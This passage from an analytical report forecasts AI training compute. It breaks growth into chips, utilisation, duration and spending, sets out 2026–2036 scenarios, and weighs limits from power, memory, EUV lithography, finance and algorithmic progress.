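| No instruction overhead | at most 1.11 | Calculated |
| 4 bits to 2, energy per operation | about 2.6 | Calculated |
| 4 bits to 2, speed at equal accuracy | 0.8 to 1.55 | Calculated from measured accuracy |
| Weights from 4 bits to 1, memory at equal accuracy | about 2 | Measured |
| Zeros from 50 to 75 per cent of weights | about 1.4 | Calculated from measured accuracy |
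| Coding of three-valued weights, speed of writing | up to 1.27 | Measured |
| Four times the memory bandwidth, speed for one user | 1.8 to 3 | Calculated |
| Computing in the memory stack, power for reading data | 2 to 3 | Guessed |
| CMOS efficiency over the H100, with the roadmap's dimensions | about 11 | Calculated |
| CMOS efficiency over the H100, at the estimated limit | 40 to 1,000 | Calculated from guessed ranges |
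| Better algorithms | unknown, about 10 in one past case | Guessed |
| AI-assisted design, cost of a new chip | unknown | Guessed |

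## What slower scaling means for forecasts of total compute

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mainly because companies have spent more on chips and run them for longer. Slower progress in chips would therefore reduce this growth only modestly over the next few years. It will matter much more once spending levels off. At recent growth rates, spending has to level off within about five years, unless AI transforms the economy first.

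### The four factors in a training run

The compute for a training run is the product of four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 100,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second:

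100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its records, at about twice that. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The four quantities multiply, so their growth rates do too. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The number of chips in leading AI supercomputers has also grown 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, so reaching the fivefold total requires a further factor of about 1.4. Some of it comes from spreading one run over several clusters, as Google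 did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The rates also cover different years, so their product need not match the total exactly.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely. The paper attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, though run length growing 1.4 times a year accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

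Utilisation is also capped at 100 per cent, so from 30 per cent it could only roughly triple. Larger clusters tend to lower it because chips spend more time waiting for data from one another. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, written when the H100 was the leading chip, projected that utilisation would fall substantially in training runs about 100 times larger than those at the time. Long-term growth therefore has to come from more chips and faster ones.

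### Dally's ten-million-fold rise

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally divided past growth between these two factors. He started from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its creators trained on two Nvidia GPUs in 2012. By about 2024, a leading model took ten million times as much compute. Each GPU had become 5,000 times faster, so running more of them in parallel had to supply the rest:

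10,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2,000

Of the 23.3 doublings in compute, 12.3 came from faster GPUs and 11.0 from using more of them. Better manufacturing, which Dally credits with a factor of three, accounts for 1.6 doublings, or 7 per cent of the total. Dally described the rise as taking ten years, which would mean growth of 5 times a year, but his dates are twelve years apart, which gives 3.8 times a year.

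This split overstates the contribution of the individual GPU. The factor of 5,000 is for 4-bit operations on sparse networks, but developers trained most large models of the period with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is only about 250 times as fast at 16 bits as the K20X of 2012 was at 32 bits. More GPUs and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of 40,000, about two-thirds of the doublings.

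The number of GPUs used in training runs fits this version better. AlexNet used two GPUs, so a 2,000-fold increase would give 4,000, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

### Spending has grown faster than chips have improved

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and the organisation's other recent estimates allow a similar split for the past few years.

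| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute to train frontier language models | 5 times (range 4 to 6) |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times, down from about 6 in 2023 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | about 3 times in 2025 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times |
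| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times (range 1.36 to 1.66) |
| Performance per watt | 1.4 times |

Growth in compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, and the figures are consistent with this. The product is 3.5 × 1.49, or 5.2-fold a year, for training runs and 1.7 × 1.49, or 2.5-fold a year, for new chips. Growth in spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in training compute. If performance per dollar improved by only 22 per cent a year instead of 49, training compute would still grow 4.3-fold a year, as long as spending kept growing at the same rate.

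OpenAI's growth shows the same pattern. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over that period. More electrical power accounts for a factor of 9.5, and better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.8.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips partly because a few companies are taking a larger share of them. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they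 start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

### Three scenarios for 2026 to 2036

If training compute grew 5 times a year for another ten years, it would multiply by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, repeating the whole rise since AlexNet. The number of chips and the amount of power and money this would take depend on how quickly chips improve.

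The scenarios below begin with a cluster that draws 1 gigawatt, about the size of today's largest sites. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, with another 1,000 watts allowed for servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster holds 500,000 chips. It costs $50 billion, which is Jensen Huang's upper estimate for a gigawatt, as The Information reports. Two recent deals for Anthropic's data centres work out at a similar $45 billion per gigawatt. The scenarios hold utilisation and duration constant, and prices exclude inflation. Extra silicon in a larger package counts as extra chips.

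- **Process gains only.** Density doubles in ten years, the power needed for the same work halves every five and a half years, and the cost of a transistor stays flat. These are roughly the rates that TSMC's figures and the wafer prices imply. Clock speed and die area do not change.
- **Process and slowing design gains.** Designers also achieve, by 2036, the whole factor of 2.5 that appears to remain in shorter numbers, lower overhead and sparsity, and training can use all of it.
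- **Doubling every generation.** A new GPU arrives every two years with twice the performance at the same power and price. This is close to the recent trend in performance per watt and slower than the trend in performance per dollar.

| By 2036 | Process gains only | Process and slowing design gains | Doubling every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | × 2 | × 5 | × 32 |
| Performance per watt | × 3.5 | × 8.8 | × 32 |
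| Performance per dollar | × 1 | × 2.5 | × 32 |
| Chips needed for 5 times a year | × 4.9 million | × 2.0 million | × 310,000 |
| Power needed | × 2.8 million | × 1.1 million | × 310,000 |
| Money needed | × 9.8 million | × 3.9 million | × 310,000 |

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year until 2036 at any plausible rate of chip improvement. Even if chip performance doubled every generation, the cluster needed in 2036 would cost about $15,000 trillion, well over a hundred times the world's annual output.

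If the supply of new chips grew at the slower rate of 2.5 times a year, the annual output of computing power would rise about 9,500-fold over the decade. With chips whose performance doubles every generation, this would require 300 times as many chips and 300 times as much power and money. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of world output, so it would have to reach $300 trillion. With process gains alone, the industry would need 4,800 times as many chips, 2,700 times as much power and 9,500 times as much money.

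A more useful calculation is how soon spending would reach a very high limit, such as $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of today's world output.

| | Process gains only | Process and slowing design gains | Doubling every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | none | 10% | 41% |
| Growth in spending needed for 2.5 times a year | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
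| Time until spending reaches $10 trillion | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| Growth in new compute once spending is constant | none | 10% a year | 41% a year |

Spending would reach its limit only a year and a half later with good chips than with poor ones, and doubling the limit to $20 trillion would add about another year. After that, with spending constant, the compute that companies buy each year would stay flat over a decade in one scenario and grow 32-fold in another. The total stock of compute would still rise for some years in every scenario, because new chips would outnumber those that wear out.

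### Power, memory and lithography machines

Forecasters have changed their minds about which physical input will run short first. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a repost of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, projected that power would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing capacity the second. It still projected that companies could train a model by 2030 that exceeded 2024's models by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* also found that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade.

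Memory and chips have since become scarcer. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. Notes on the interview in 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* list the bottlenecks as advanced packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, logic wafers and memory from 2026, and lithography machines from 2028 to 2030.

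Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It produces about 70 a year and should reach about 100 a year by 2030, when some 700 will exist. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so 700 machines could supply at most 200 gigawatts a year. He put new capacity in America at 20 gigawatts in 2026. Rising from 20 to 200 gigawatts in four years means growing about 1.8-fold a year. With performance per watt growing 1.4-fold a year, compute could still grow about 2.5-fold a year until 2030. Actual growth should be slower, because this calculation assumes that no EUV machine makes chips for phones or personal computers, and its 2026 figure leaves out capacity that companies are adding outside America.

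Once nearly every machine is in use, growth depends on new machines and on how much compute each wafer provides. Adding 100 machines to 700 raises capacity by 14 per cent a year. Under the three scenarios, new compute would then grow by 22, 34 or 62 per cent a year. Transistor density matters a great deal here because printing time is scarce and denser chips make better use of it, although newer processes may need more printing steps.

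Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reaches a similar result, with annual growth in AI compute falling from 3.4 times historically and 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of EUV lithography. It starts from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025. That report forecast that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production 1.65. At that pace, the stock would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, so the forecast was slightly low.

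Construction time could also slow the growth of total compute. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors will expand in steps and wait for the returns on each, and that larger steps take longer. A company can buy $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years. Investments of around $300 billion would require a new leading-edge chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch estimates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

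So far the delay has not appeared. The analysis assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both since expanded their compute faster than that. It also projected that Meta's Hyperion site would not pass 1.5 gigawatts until late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of any data centre today. The longest lead times, for new factories, have yet to be tested at this scale.

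### Whether the money runs out first

Growth can also stop because investors lose patience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. It warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

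Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion. Of the debt, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guarantees much of $30 billion of this TPU debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

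This is good evidence for the next two or three years, but not for much longer. Most of the lending relied on guarantees from richer suppliers, whose resources are limited. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Information describes capital as already the main bottleneck. It cites a projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost almost $7 trillion to meet.

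Epoch AI accepts that compute cannot outgrow the economy for long. If the leading developers use up the existing supply and still want to quadruple their compute each year, capital spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49), from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. That would be affordable only if AI accelerated economic growth.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for such an acceleration. It assumes that expanding too fast becomes disproportionately expensive, that chips lose value quickly and that heat limits total usable compute. Even so, it implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, which Epoch AI calls dubious. The model does not represent in detail how long factories and power stations take to build, and its optimum does not show what cautious investors will do.

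### How much compute better algorithms save

Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute required halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of 3 a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived a factor of 3.5 a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

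Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only 1.6× a year when training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how little compute later models need to match an ability an earlier model already had. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year.

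| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Algorithms alone, same data and model size |
| Epoch AI, 231 models | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | Initial training on text |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3 | Running costs of open models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | Software tasks |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including better data |
| MIRI | about 60 | Catching up with an existing ability |

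Much of the spread in these estimates comes from data. A small model can be trained with far less compute if it learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. This helps developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier, because someone has to train the large model first. The estimates near 3 are therefore a better guide to frontier progress than MIRI's 60, though none of them fully covers the newer training that teaches models to reason.

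If algorithms improve threefold a year, "effective compute" (physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms) has been growing about 15-fold a year. With constant spending, it would grow between 3-fold and 4.2-fold a year in the three scenarios. That is still rapid, so a stall in hardware would not by itself stop AI from improving.

Algorithms may not keep improving as fast without more compute, however. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may instead come from a few old ones that help more as runs get larger, and that part would fade if runs stopped growing. The experiments were tiny, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

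Data could also become a limit. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations might ideally need 400 trillion tokens of text, more than all of Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. Developers can reuse text several times or generate more, but the shortage reduces the benefit of additional chips.

### What a slowdown would do to the pace of AI

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon of AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as how long a person takes to do software tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

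In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Both the horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, which implies a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the exponential rate, so if compute takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete such tasks 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

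OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. If purchases stayed constant and GPU performance doubled every generation, both would double only every two years. If design gains slowed, the horizon would double about every seven and a half years.

Two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a test of one part of the model. Within each family, the training method is much the same and only the compute differs. Horizons lengthened with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening among the largest models. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it does not test whether algorithmic progress would slow down too.

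That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. AI systems are also doing more of the research, and the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without many more experiments, the delays would be shorter than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. If experiments remain the bottleneck, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.
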